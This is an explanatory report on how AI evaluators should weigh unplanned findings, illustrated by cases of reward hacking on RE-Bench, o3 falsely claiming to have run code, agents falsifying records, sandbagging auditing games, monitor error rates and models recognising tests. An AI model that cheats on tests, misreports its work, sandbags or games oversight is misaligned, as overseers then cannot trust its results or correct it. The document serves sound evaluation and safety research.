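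How much an outright refusal should count against a developer depends on what was requested. Refusing to hand over model weights is normal and should hardly count. Refusing to let an evaluator bound by confidentiality read one month of monitoring logs on site, when competitors have allowed it, is much more suspicious. Refusing to confirm a simple fact in writing, such as that the tested version is the one customers will use, can also be suspicious, because confirming it reveals no trade secret. Lawyers may still object to such a statement because it creates liability, so the evaluator should ask whether they would accept more cautious wording.

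A knowingly false statement is by far the strongest evidence because innocent developers so rarely need to make one. This is true even though most developers with a problem would probably not risk lying. Suppose only 20% of developers with a serious problem would lie about it to an evaluator, and 1% of innocent developers would tell a similar lie for some other reason. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and a lie raises the probability of a serious problem from 10% to about 69%.

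But false statements are often mistakes. If 10% of innocent developers gave the same wrong answer by accident, and the evaluator could not tell a mistake from a lie, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability to about 18%, the same as for an ordinary refusal. The evaluator therefore needs to find out whether the person who made the statement knew it was false. Signs include whether the developer corrected it without being asked, whether an internal document contradicted it at the time, and whether the developer's mistakes nearly always make the model look safer. An evaluator who cannot find this out can still report that the statement was false, since that requires no judgment about motives.

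## How reliable unplanned findings from test records are

Many incidental findings come from the records of tests that evaluators ran for another purpose. An evaluator who reads enough transcripts, scores and system logs will eventually find something odd, and then has to decide how seriously to take a finding that no test was designed to produce.

The reliability of an unplanned finding depends partly on whether it concerns an event or a pattern. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an event happened, such as a model logging in to a real company's database. Anthropic first found six affected runs among 141,006, and those six would be just as real if it had searched a billion. But if the finding is a pattern, such as a model scoring lower when it mentions being tested, how the evaluator came across it matters a great deal.

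### Exploratory and confirmatory evidence

Evidence is exploratory if the researcher noticed the pattern while looking through the data, and confirmatory if the researcher stated the question first and then collected data that could have given a different answer. Exploration is how people find problems they had not thought of. But the researcher picked the pattern because it appeared in the data, so the same data cannot also confirm it.

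Suppose an evaluator finishes a planned test of coding skill and then makes forty unplanned checks on the transcripts, such as whether the model does worse in Spanish or cuts corners after a failure. The checks are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning that it shows a difference when there is none. If there is nothing to find, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The evaluator therefore has about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, and should expect two on average. If it publishes only a check that found a difference, readers will see a result that chance would produce in only 1 check in 20, and will not know about the other 39 checks.

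Some alarms may be correct. If two of the forty checks concern real problems, and each has an 80% chance of detecting its problem, the evaluator can expect 1.6 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. A single unplanned alarm would then be slightly more likely to be false than true, which is enough to justify investigating it but not announcing it.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each check. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.125% brings the chance of any false alarm among the forty checks back to about 5%, but the stricter checks will miss more real problems. It is usually better to collect fresh runs and repeat the check that raised the alarm, because a false alarm has only a 5% chance of recurring.

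The calculation simplifies real work. Checks on the same transcripts are seldom independent, so false alarms tend to occur together, and the evaluator may mistake three results of one accident for three pieces of evidence. The number of checks is also unknown, because a person reading transcripts notices hundreds of things that seem normal and writes down only the one that doesn't.

Evaluators can also wrongly conclude that a behaviour never happens because they have not seen it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent runs is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A behaviour that is absent from 300 test runs may therefore still have a rate of about 1%. At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would misbehave about 10,000 times daily. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without misbehaviour.

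Even the 1% limit holds only if the runs are independent and the evaluator would recognise the behaviour. Three hundred runs spread over ten tasks mostly show how the model behaves on those ten tasks. If the evaluator's monitoring software misses one case in six, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an unplanned finding can affect a planned measurement. According to Transformer, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The result depended on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

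| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far above the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the attempts in which a model cheated may bias its measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a hard task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The true rate depends on how many of the six the model could have solved honestly, which the evaluator cannot determine from the transcripts. Discarding attempts also wastes data, and it left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that are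 most informative about a strong model.

An evaluator could learn more by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again. The cheating rate might change too, since METR believes it depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of each task. The rate describes how the model behaved in one particular test, and another evaluator using other tasks could get a very different rate.

METR still judged that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of its strongest competitors, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. So METR's unplanned finding, that the model cheats, was better supported than the measurement it had planned. METR's post would be more useful if it gave the cheating rate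 as well as a comparison with other models.

### Two findings from 2025 and what became of them

METR had run into the same problem a year earlier. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several models, especially OpenAI's o3, cheated in tests of programming and AI research skills. o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the code that calculated its score on RE-Bench.

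METR also tried changing the instructions, but o3 still cheated in most runs. The results appear in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The review reports that o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when METR asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when METR told it that the work would help Alzheimer's research. The small differences may mean nothing. If each prompt had 20 runs, for example, 80% and 70% would differ by only two runs.

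A software engineer on a training course later spent a week repeating part of this work. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* covers a single task, speeding up a program that trains a model, on which METR had found cheating in nearly every run. o3 also cheated in all 10 of the engineer's runs. Telling it not to copy the existing model made no difference, nor did much longer and clearer instructions. With an added warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in 3 of 10 runs. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, the cheating came back.

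The drop from 10 to 3 is unlikely to be luck, even with so few runs. If the warning had no effect, a drop that large would occur in about one in 650 experiments. The engineer tried four changes and only one worked, so the chance of seeing such a drop at least once by luck is closer to four in 650, which is still small.

The measurement is a bigger worry because an AI judge decided which runs were honest, and the engineer had tested the judge on only a few examples. The judge also read the task's instructions, so the warning about cheating may have influenced it as well as o3. A threat of disqualification may also lead a model to hide its cheating, as in the Hugging Face incident, where agents falsified parts of their own records to avoid disqualification.

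The other finding came from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025) describes how o3 claimed to have done things it could not have done, such as running code when it had no tool for that. In one conversation, it claimed to have checked with a program that a number was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, o3 blamed a copying mistake. Transluce then used an AI system to hold many more conversations with o3 and found the behaviour repeatedly. Because that system was trying to provoke false claims, its results could not show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

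Transluce suggested several possible causes for o3's false claims, including that the model could no longer see its reasoning from earlier in the conversation. When asked how it reached an answer, the model might then have no record to consult and invent a plausible explanation. The claims would still be false, but they would be weak evidence that it planned to deceive anyone.

OpenAI confirmed in its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 the basic finding that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported finishing tasks it had not finished. By then, the company had built tests for this and trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not do something.

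| Setting | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of ordinary use, as flagged by a monitor | 4.8% | 2.1% |

Both figures for o3 are accurate, but either could be quoted selectively, the 87% to alarm people or the 4.8% to reassure them. The 87% comes from the missing-image test, which creates the conditions in which o3 was most likely to invent something. The 4.8%, in the last row, is how often this happened in everyday conversations. The last row is also the better guide to how much GPT-5 had improved, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on situations much like those in the first three rows. The rate fell by a little over half in everyday conversations, compared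 with nearly nine-tenths on the missing-image questions.

More recent work leaves little doubt that both behaviours are real and common. In August 2026, Transluce examined transcripts of people using AI models for actual programming. According to Rogero, it often found models exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and it classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is less clear. Two studies found that they generally do, with OpenAI's models an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third study found less cheating by more capable models. An evaluator who had seen only o3 might well have predicted a steady rise in cheating from that one unusual model.

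### Where the errors come from

A faulty test can make a model look worse or better than it is. OpenAI recommends treating broken problems as a standard risk, because tasks often have missing files, unreliable services, ambiguous instructions, or scorers that reject correct answers. A model that invents the contents of a missing file has still done something wrong, but the evaluator has learned how it behaves when files are missing, which may be rare in practice. Faults can also make a record look less serious than it is. Irregular's machines were online, so what looked like a simulated attack was a real one.

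Scoring errors can be just as misleading. When GPT-5.5 scored poorly on one of its safety tests, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text with disallowed content. OpenAI's rules permit such translations, but a reader who saw only the score could not have known that nothing was wrong with the model's behaviour.

A finding can be misleading because of how the evaluator defined a behavior, even when the scorer works perfectly. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which a model faced an impossible coding task. Under Apollo's original definition of deception, the model acted deceptively in 57% of the samples. Under a stricter definition that Apollo adopted later, the rate was 2.1%. The change also weakened a wider pattern in Apollo's results, in which models seemed to deceive less when they suspected an alignment test. The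 coding task had helped create that pattern because the model seldom suspected a test there but was often counted as deceptive. An evaluator looking for patterns could easily have published this one before anyone checked the definition.

The raw chain of thought is useful but incomplete. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes experiments on whether a monitor could tell that a model had used a clue to reach its answer. When the model had to reason in writing to use the clue, the text nearly always revealed enough for the monitor to tell. When a clue is simple enough to use without writing anything down, the text may not mention it. So if a transcript contains no trace of an elaborate plan, that is fairly good evidence that the model had none, but the lack of any mention of a simple shortcut is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use one. In another study that Rogero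 cites, models gave an explicit written reason in 72% of their cheating episodes. In the rest, a monitor would have to judge by the actions.

Evaluators increasingly depend on AI tools to read transcripts, and many of even a good tool's flags will be wrong when it looks for something rare. For example, a monitor might catch 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If 4% of all responses are deceptive, about 78% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are deceptive, fewer than half are. OpenAI tested the monitor behind its o3 and GPT-5 figures on a set of internal conversations, where it caught 84% of the deceptive ones and 81% of its flags were correct. That 81% could be quite different in ordinary use, where deception may be rarer or harder to recognise than in the test set.

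The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. A representative sample must include transcripts that the automated tool did not flag, because an evaluator who reviews only the flagged ones will find false alarms but not the problems the tool missed.

Finally, people remember quotations much better than rates, even though a rate can be more informative. Rogero's review reproduces passages in which OpenAI models decide to cheat during training, one of which ends "Let's hack." The passages prove that this happened, but they would read the same if it happened in half of all runs or one in a million. The review also mentions that Anthropic found 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions,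 so if Anthropic ran each one once, the model tried this on about 1.4% of them.

### Following up an unexpected observation

An evaluator can rule out most of these errors by following up in a fixed order. Suppose an evaluator testing coding skill notices a final message in which the model claims that its program passed every check. The transcript shows that the model never ran the checks.

The evaluator first saves the record, including a copy of the test environment. It also writes down how it found the message and roughly how many other transcripts it had read by then, because it will not remember this accurately a month later.

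The evaluator then runs the same task 20 more times, without changing anything, to see whether the behaviour recurs. If the false claim appears in six of the runs, it was not a one-off. If it appears in none, the evaluator should not dismiss it yet, because 20 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

Next, the evaluator varies the setting one thing at a time. For example, the tool for running the checks may have kept timing out. If the false claims disappear when the tool works, the evaluator has a narrower finding, that the model claims success when its tools fail. The evaluator should also vary how long the model can work, because some behaviour may appear only in long runs. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance in a cyber exercise by up to 59%.

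The evaluator now knows what to count, so it writes down a definition of a false claim and applies it to a random sample of 300 transcripts from the whole evaluation. It leaves out the transcript that prompted the question, because including a case chosen for being odd would inflate the rate. If nine of the 300 contain a false claim, the estimated rate is 3%, with a likely range of roughly 1.5% to 5.5%.

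The evaluator then asks the developer for an explanation. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. One way to do this is to treat the explanation as a new prediction and test it. If the developer blames a software update for the false claims, they should stop when the evaluator goes back to the earlier version.

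Finally, someone else checks the work. A colleague who does not know the expected answer can label a mixture of suspicious and ordinary transcripts. A second organisation that runs the tasks on its own machines is a stronger check, because a fault in the first evaluator's set-up will not affect its results.

| Stage | What the evaluator can now claim | Action it normally justifies |
|---|---|---|
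| Preserve the record | It saw this once | Recording it |
| Reproduce | It happens again under the same conditions | Investigating further, even if this takes time from planned tests |
| Vary the setting | It happens under these conditions and not those | Telling the developer, with enough detail to repeat it |
| Count the rate | It happens this often in these tests | Pressing the developer for an explanation |
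| Hear the developer's explanation | The innocent explanations do or do not fit | Telling a regulator, if the matter is serious and the explanation fails |
| Have someone else check | Others reach the same result | Publishing it as an established finding |

The table covers a pattern in a model's behaviour, so evaluators will need to adapt it for other findings. An evaluator that cannot tell which version it is testing should ask the developer on the first day, because the later steps depend on the answer. For a break-in at a real company, evaluators should look for a second record of the event, such as the company's server logs, instead of trying to reproduce it. An evaluator with three weeks may get no further than counting. It can still report the behaviour, as long as it doesn't present it as confirmed.

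### Warning others before confirmation

When a finding suggests that someone is in danger, waiting for all six stages can do more harm than a mistaken warning. For example, suppose a log seems to show that a model has broken into a stranger's website. A false alarm would take the owner about five hours to check. If the breach is real, warning the owner today instead of next week would save 200 hours of repairs. The warning is worth sending if the chance of a real breach is above 5 in 200, or 2.5%. A single ambiguous log entry could easily make a breach that likely.

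The calculation favors warning the owner because the owner can act on the warning and the evaluator can easily retract it. A general suspicion that a model is deceptive gives no particular person anything to fix and can't easily be retracted. Publishing is also different, since a false accusation may harm a developer far more than the loss of five hours would. Urgency therefore justifies a private warning to the people at risk, or to an authority that can reach them, and seldom anything more.

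The warning should describe what the evaluator saw and when, and say that it has not confirmed the breach. The evaluator should also stop the test, as UK AISI did within about an hour in July 2026. Stopping needs even less evidence than a warning, because a test that turns out to be harmless can start again. The evaluator should save its records before anyone begins repairs, because repairs may erase the traces needed to establish what happened.

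### Fixing the plan in advance and following leads

Researchers in other fields guard against selection after the fact by pre-registering their studies, which means publicly recording their questions, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, two did. Other things changed over those decades, including the quality of ordinary care, but it seems likely that some of the earlier successes came from researchers choosing their main outcome after seeing the results.

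AI evaluators face similar temptations because they can choose among many tasks, prompts, scoring rules and definitions, and a dramatic result brings attention. Pre-registration also makes it harder for developers to claim that an evaluator went looking for something bad to say. Publishing the plan beforehand would let a developer prepare its model for the test, so the evaluator could instead leave a sealed copy with a third party until the work is over.

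A rule against reporting anything outside the plan would still be a mistake. METR, for example, was measuring o3's skill when it found the model cheating. Models also change faster than evaluation plans, so an evaluator that wrote its questions in early 2025 might have had none about models falsely claiming to have run code. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process but let auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

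An evaluator can explore transcripts freely and still test what it finds if it sets aside a random half before reading anything. When it finds a pattern in the other half, it writes down a definition and a prediction, then opens the reserved half and tests the prediction once. This requires no extra runs. It does not protect against a fault in the test environment, which would affect both halves equally, so the evaluator still needs to vary the setting.

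Evaluators can then label each finding in the report by how they reached it. A planned result needs only a note of any departures from the plan. The International Network already asks evaluators who adjust a test as they go to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An unplanned finding needs a fuller account of how it was found and checked. For the false claims about passing checks, the label might read: "This finding is exploratory. We noticed it in one transcript while reviewing scores, then found it in 9 of 300 others chosen at random. We made about thirty other unplanned checks, listed in the appendix. The developer attributes it to a tool fault, and repairing the tool made it rarer but did not stop it."

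With a label like this, a regulator or customer can decide how much to rely on the finding, and the next evaluator knows what to test. People who quote the report may drop the label, especially if the finding is alarming, but they sometimes keep it. Transformer could have led its coverage of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a time horizon of 270 hours, but its headline was about the testers being unable to measure the model.

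## Experiments on detecting what a model conceals

An evaluator who suspects that a real model is hiding something may never learn whether the suspicion was right. Researchers avoid this problem by running auditing games. A red team trains a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal or a habit of underperforming on tests. A blue team then tries to find the property without knowing how the red team trained the model. Because the red team knows what the property is, researchers can count the blue team's mistakes.

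In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with a reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining activity inside the network, and trying prompts that might lead the model to reveal the objective.

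Access to the weights and the data probably helped the successful teams, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence of how much. The successful teams had both, so the result also doesn't show which mattered more. The only model in the game had a hidden objective, so the game could not measure how often auditors wrongly conclude that a model has one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging games

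*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added innocent models. The red team, at UK AISI, submitted two models that sandbagged, meaning they scored well below their real ability on at least one test, and three that did not. Some models of both kinds also had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to test whether the blue team would mistake these for signs of deception. To prove that the sandbagging models could do better, the red team built in a trigger that restored their performance.

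The blue team received the weights, the test transcripts, and a weaker model it knew to be innocent. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes. A probe is a simple formula that scores the activity inside the network, and these probes were fitted to examples of honest and dishonest statements. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

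| Result | Phase one: transcripts, prompts and probes | Phase two: training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Innocent models wrongly accused | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each of the five models would have classified two or three correctly on average. After phase one, the blue team was confident that only one of the models should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. Its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes.

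One of the models that was not sandbagging was a copy of the comparison model, padded to look much larger. The blue team gave a 95% chance that it was sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of that size to do better. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably overstated its confidence. An evaluator who expects a high score because the developer reported one could make the same mistake.

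Training was the most useful method. The blue team trained each model it had time for on a single correct answer to a test, then measured how much the model's score rose. This exposed the sandbagger that phase one had missed. The researchers later found that training would have raised the other sandbagger's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where that model underperformed, but the blue team had run out of time. Training also raised an innocent model's score by 10 points on a science test, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

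Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to bring out a model's full ability. This helps developers learn how dangerous a model could be, but an evaluator still wouldn't know whether the model had been concealing anything beforehand.

In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the innocent models, which had no planted oddities. This suggests that false alarms depend heavily on how strange innocent models look. The two games involved only one blue team and ten models, too few to reliably estimate error rates for evaluators in general.

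### AuditBench

Human auditing games are slow, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the blue team with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

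The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
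| Conversation, plus adjustments inside the network meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools for examining the network's internals helped modestly on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. In one of the best cases, the agent found one version of the opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's activity into features that people can label, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation. But it found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when a second model wrote the prompts, so it did not need access to the internals.

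Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse because it followed false leads. When the researchers adjusted a model to be more honest, it often confessed to faults it did not have. An evaluator who gets a confession this way still has to check it against the model's behaviour.

The teams with deeper access won the 2025 game, but they also had the training data, which the AuditBench agent never saw. That may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two results. The agent also ran on a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of raw tools. The benchmark therefore does not show how much a stronger auditor could learn from a model's internals.

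AuditBench covers far more behaviours than the earlier games, but it doesn't replace UK AISI's results on false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. Also, unlike a real evaluator, the agent isn't penalised for up to nine wrong guesses.

### Why planted properties differ from natural ones

Some planted properties are probably easier to find than natural ones. Red teams usually create them with a short burst of narrow training, which can leave clear traces inside the network. A behaviour that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbagging models may have been easier to train out of underperforming than a model that had its own reasons to underperform and might resist the training. Blue teams also know that someone has probably planted something, whereas an evaluator of an ordinary model does not know whether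 there is anything to find.

Other features make planted properties harder to find. UK AISI's red team trained the underperformance directly into its models, so the models did not need to reason about when to underperform, and the blue team could not find such reasoning in what they wrote. A current model that decided to sandbag on its own might have to work out a plan in its chain of thought. The red team's models also may not have represented themselves as deceptive, which would leave less for a probe to detect.

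*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a model with a planted behaviour shows that behaviour, remains as capable as before, and looks natural in its writing and internal activity. According to its review, the 2025 study of hidden objectives explicitly reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared. If a model with a planted behaviour writes oddly on every subject, an auditing tool may succeed by detecting the odd writing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

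Most of these planted models, including all of AuditBench's main ones and both of UK AISI's final sandbaggers, were built from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 Meta model much weaker than today's leading models. The success rates are useful for comparing tools under known conditions, but they are a poor guide to the chance of catching a 2026 model that conceals something.

### Evaluation awareness in 2025 and 2026 models

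Ordinary training already produces evaluation awareness, so researchers do not need to plant it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier measurements. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer would reject. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced both, and most recent reports describe similar or greater awareness.

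OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's finding that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because, according to OpenAI, Apollo did not have Sol's chain of thought. Apollo may therefore have seen less of Sol's reasoning than of GPT-5.5's, which casts some doubt on the earlier report in Transformer that Sol remarked on tests far less often than GPT-5.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three Claude models and GPT-5 in which UK AISI had the full chain of thought only for the Claude models.

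Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models also describe unspoken awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 but could often tell them from real use without saying so. Anthropic later found significant awareness in Mythos 5 that was "not always verbalized", and reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned such awareness significantly more than earlier models. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic noted some "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness but found that the model's written reasoning reflected its later behaviour well.

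Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models recognize tests by showing them 746 transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

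These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Nobody has checked whether the models answered honestly. Counts of written remarks miss any recognition that a model doesn't put in writing. Li and colleagues also found that about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the transcript, so even a careful comparison can partly measure writing style.

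### What awareness does to a test result

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from o3 recognising the tests. The problem remains for newer models, which recognise tests at least as well as o3.

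Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks a situation is real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. In 1,000 test runs, it recognises the test 800 times and says so in 500 of them. It misbehaves in 20 of the other 200 runs, so the evaluator measures a rate of 2%. If the evaluator discards the 500 runs in which the model said it was being tested, the rate rises to 20 in 500, or 4%, which is still far below 10%.

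OpenAI made a correction of this kind for Astra. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff in a simulation and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Awareness shown in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the reasoning didn't show might explain part of it.

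The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. OpenAI's reassurance is reasonable for internal coding work, but outsiders can learn less from it about other uses of the model.

Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model was so often aware of the tests and Apollo had only three days. A critic on the forum LessWrong goes further in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, arguing that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

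A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a bad result less worrying. UK AISI put Astra in a simulated cyber test where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But according to the system card, models from other developers have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope, so this belief is not a reliable safeguard.

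### Bad aims, test recognition or training

A model that underperforms, hides its reasoning or remarks on a test may have an aim that its developer would reject. It may also have recognised the test without acting on this, or be repeating a habit from training. Proof that a model is underperforming is therefore not proof that it has bad aims. UK AISI's planted sandbaggers underperformed only because the red team had trained them to, and they probably had no further aim. Taylor and colleagues note that careless training could cause the same behaviour by accident.

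Training is also the best explanation for many remarks about testing. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their abilities, and that the increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. A secret aim would not easily explain why a model thinks about grading in a game. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, the researchers never saw the model adopt a malicious persona, and they regard metagaming as broadly useful reasoning.

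A model that learned to think about graders because it helped in training may still behave better when it thinks it is being graded, which would make the test less valid. OpenAI therefore separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to show. To detect oversight gaming, OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought, but acknowledges that this cannot prove the thoughts caused the behaviour.

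When a model hides its reasoning, an evaluator should also check whether it needed to write any reasoning down to do the task. OpenAI found that Astra includes less incriminating information in its chain of thought than earlier models and can do many more tasks without one. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and it is still investigating the cause. It also found that Astra could underperform without detection when told to, which is evidence that the model can do this but not that it would do so by choice.

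Evaluators can separate the explanations better by changing the conditions and comparing the results.

| What the evaluator changes | If the model has a bad aim | If it only recognises tests | If it has a habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a high score will lead to | Its performance shifts in the direction that serves the aim | It performs the same | It usually performs the same |
| How much the setting looks like a test | It behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking | It makes fewer remarks and behaves the same | It may keep the habit, unless training tied it to tests |
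| Which stage of training the model comes from | The aim may appear at any stage | Recognition improves as the model becomes more capable | The habit grows during the training that rewards it |

In the earlier example of a three-week cyber test, the evaluator could tell the model in half the runs that a high score would lead to a wider release, and in the other half that it would lead to restrictions. If scores fall only in the runs that mention restrictions, and the same thing happens when the evaluator rewords the instructions, a preference for avoiding restrictions becomes a serious possibility. If scores are the same in both groups, the evaluator should look more closely for a faulty set-up or a trained habit.

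These comparisons are not conclusive, because training can create a bad aim as well as a habit, and a model may recognise the purpose of the comparison. Apollo's labelling task included a similar comparison. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained that false labels would cause harm. This is evidence that Astra did not aim to cause that harm, but the explanation may also have made the test's purpose more obvious.

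A model's remark about being tested is now very weak evidence of bad aims by itself, because models make such remarks so often that those with bad aims can't be much more likely to make them than those without. Unexplained underperformance is better evidence, but mainly of hidden ability rather than bad aims. The strongest evidence of a bad aim would be concealment that repeatedly varies with what the model stands to gain or lose, in settings where no known training rewarded concealment.

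### How far a signal from inside the model can go

A model's internal signals could in principle reveal something that it leaves out of its writing. In UK AISI's game, the probes correctly gave high scores to the sandbagger that the blue team cleared in phase one, but the team did not trust them enough to change its answer. It had reason to doubt them, since they also reacted to double negatives in an innocent model and failed on the other sandbagger. The team discovered that failure by telling the model to underperform and seeing that the probe's scores did not rise. Other evaluators could use the same check.

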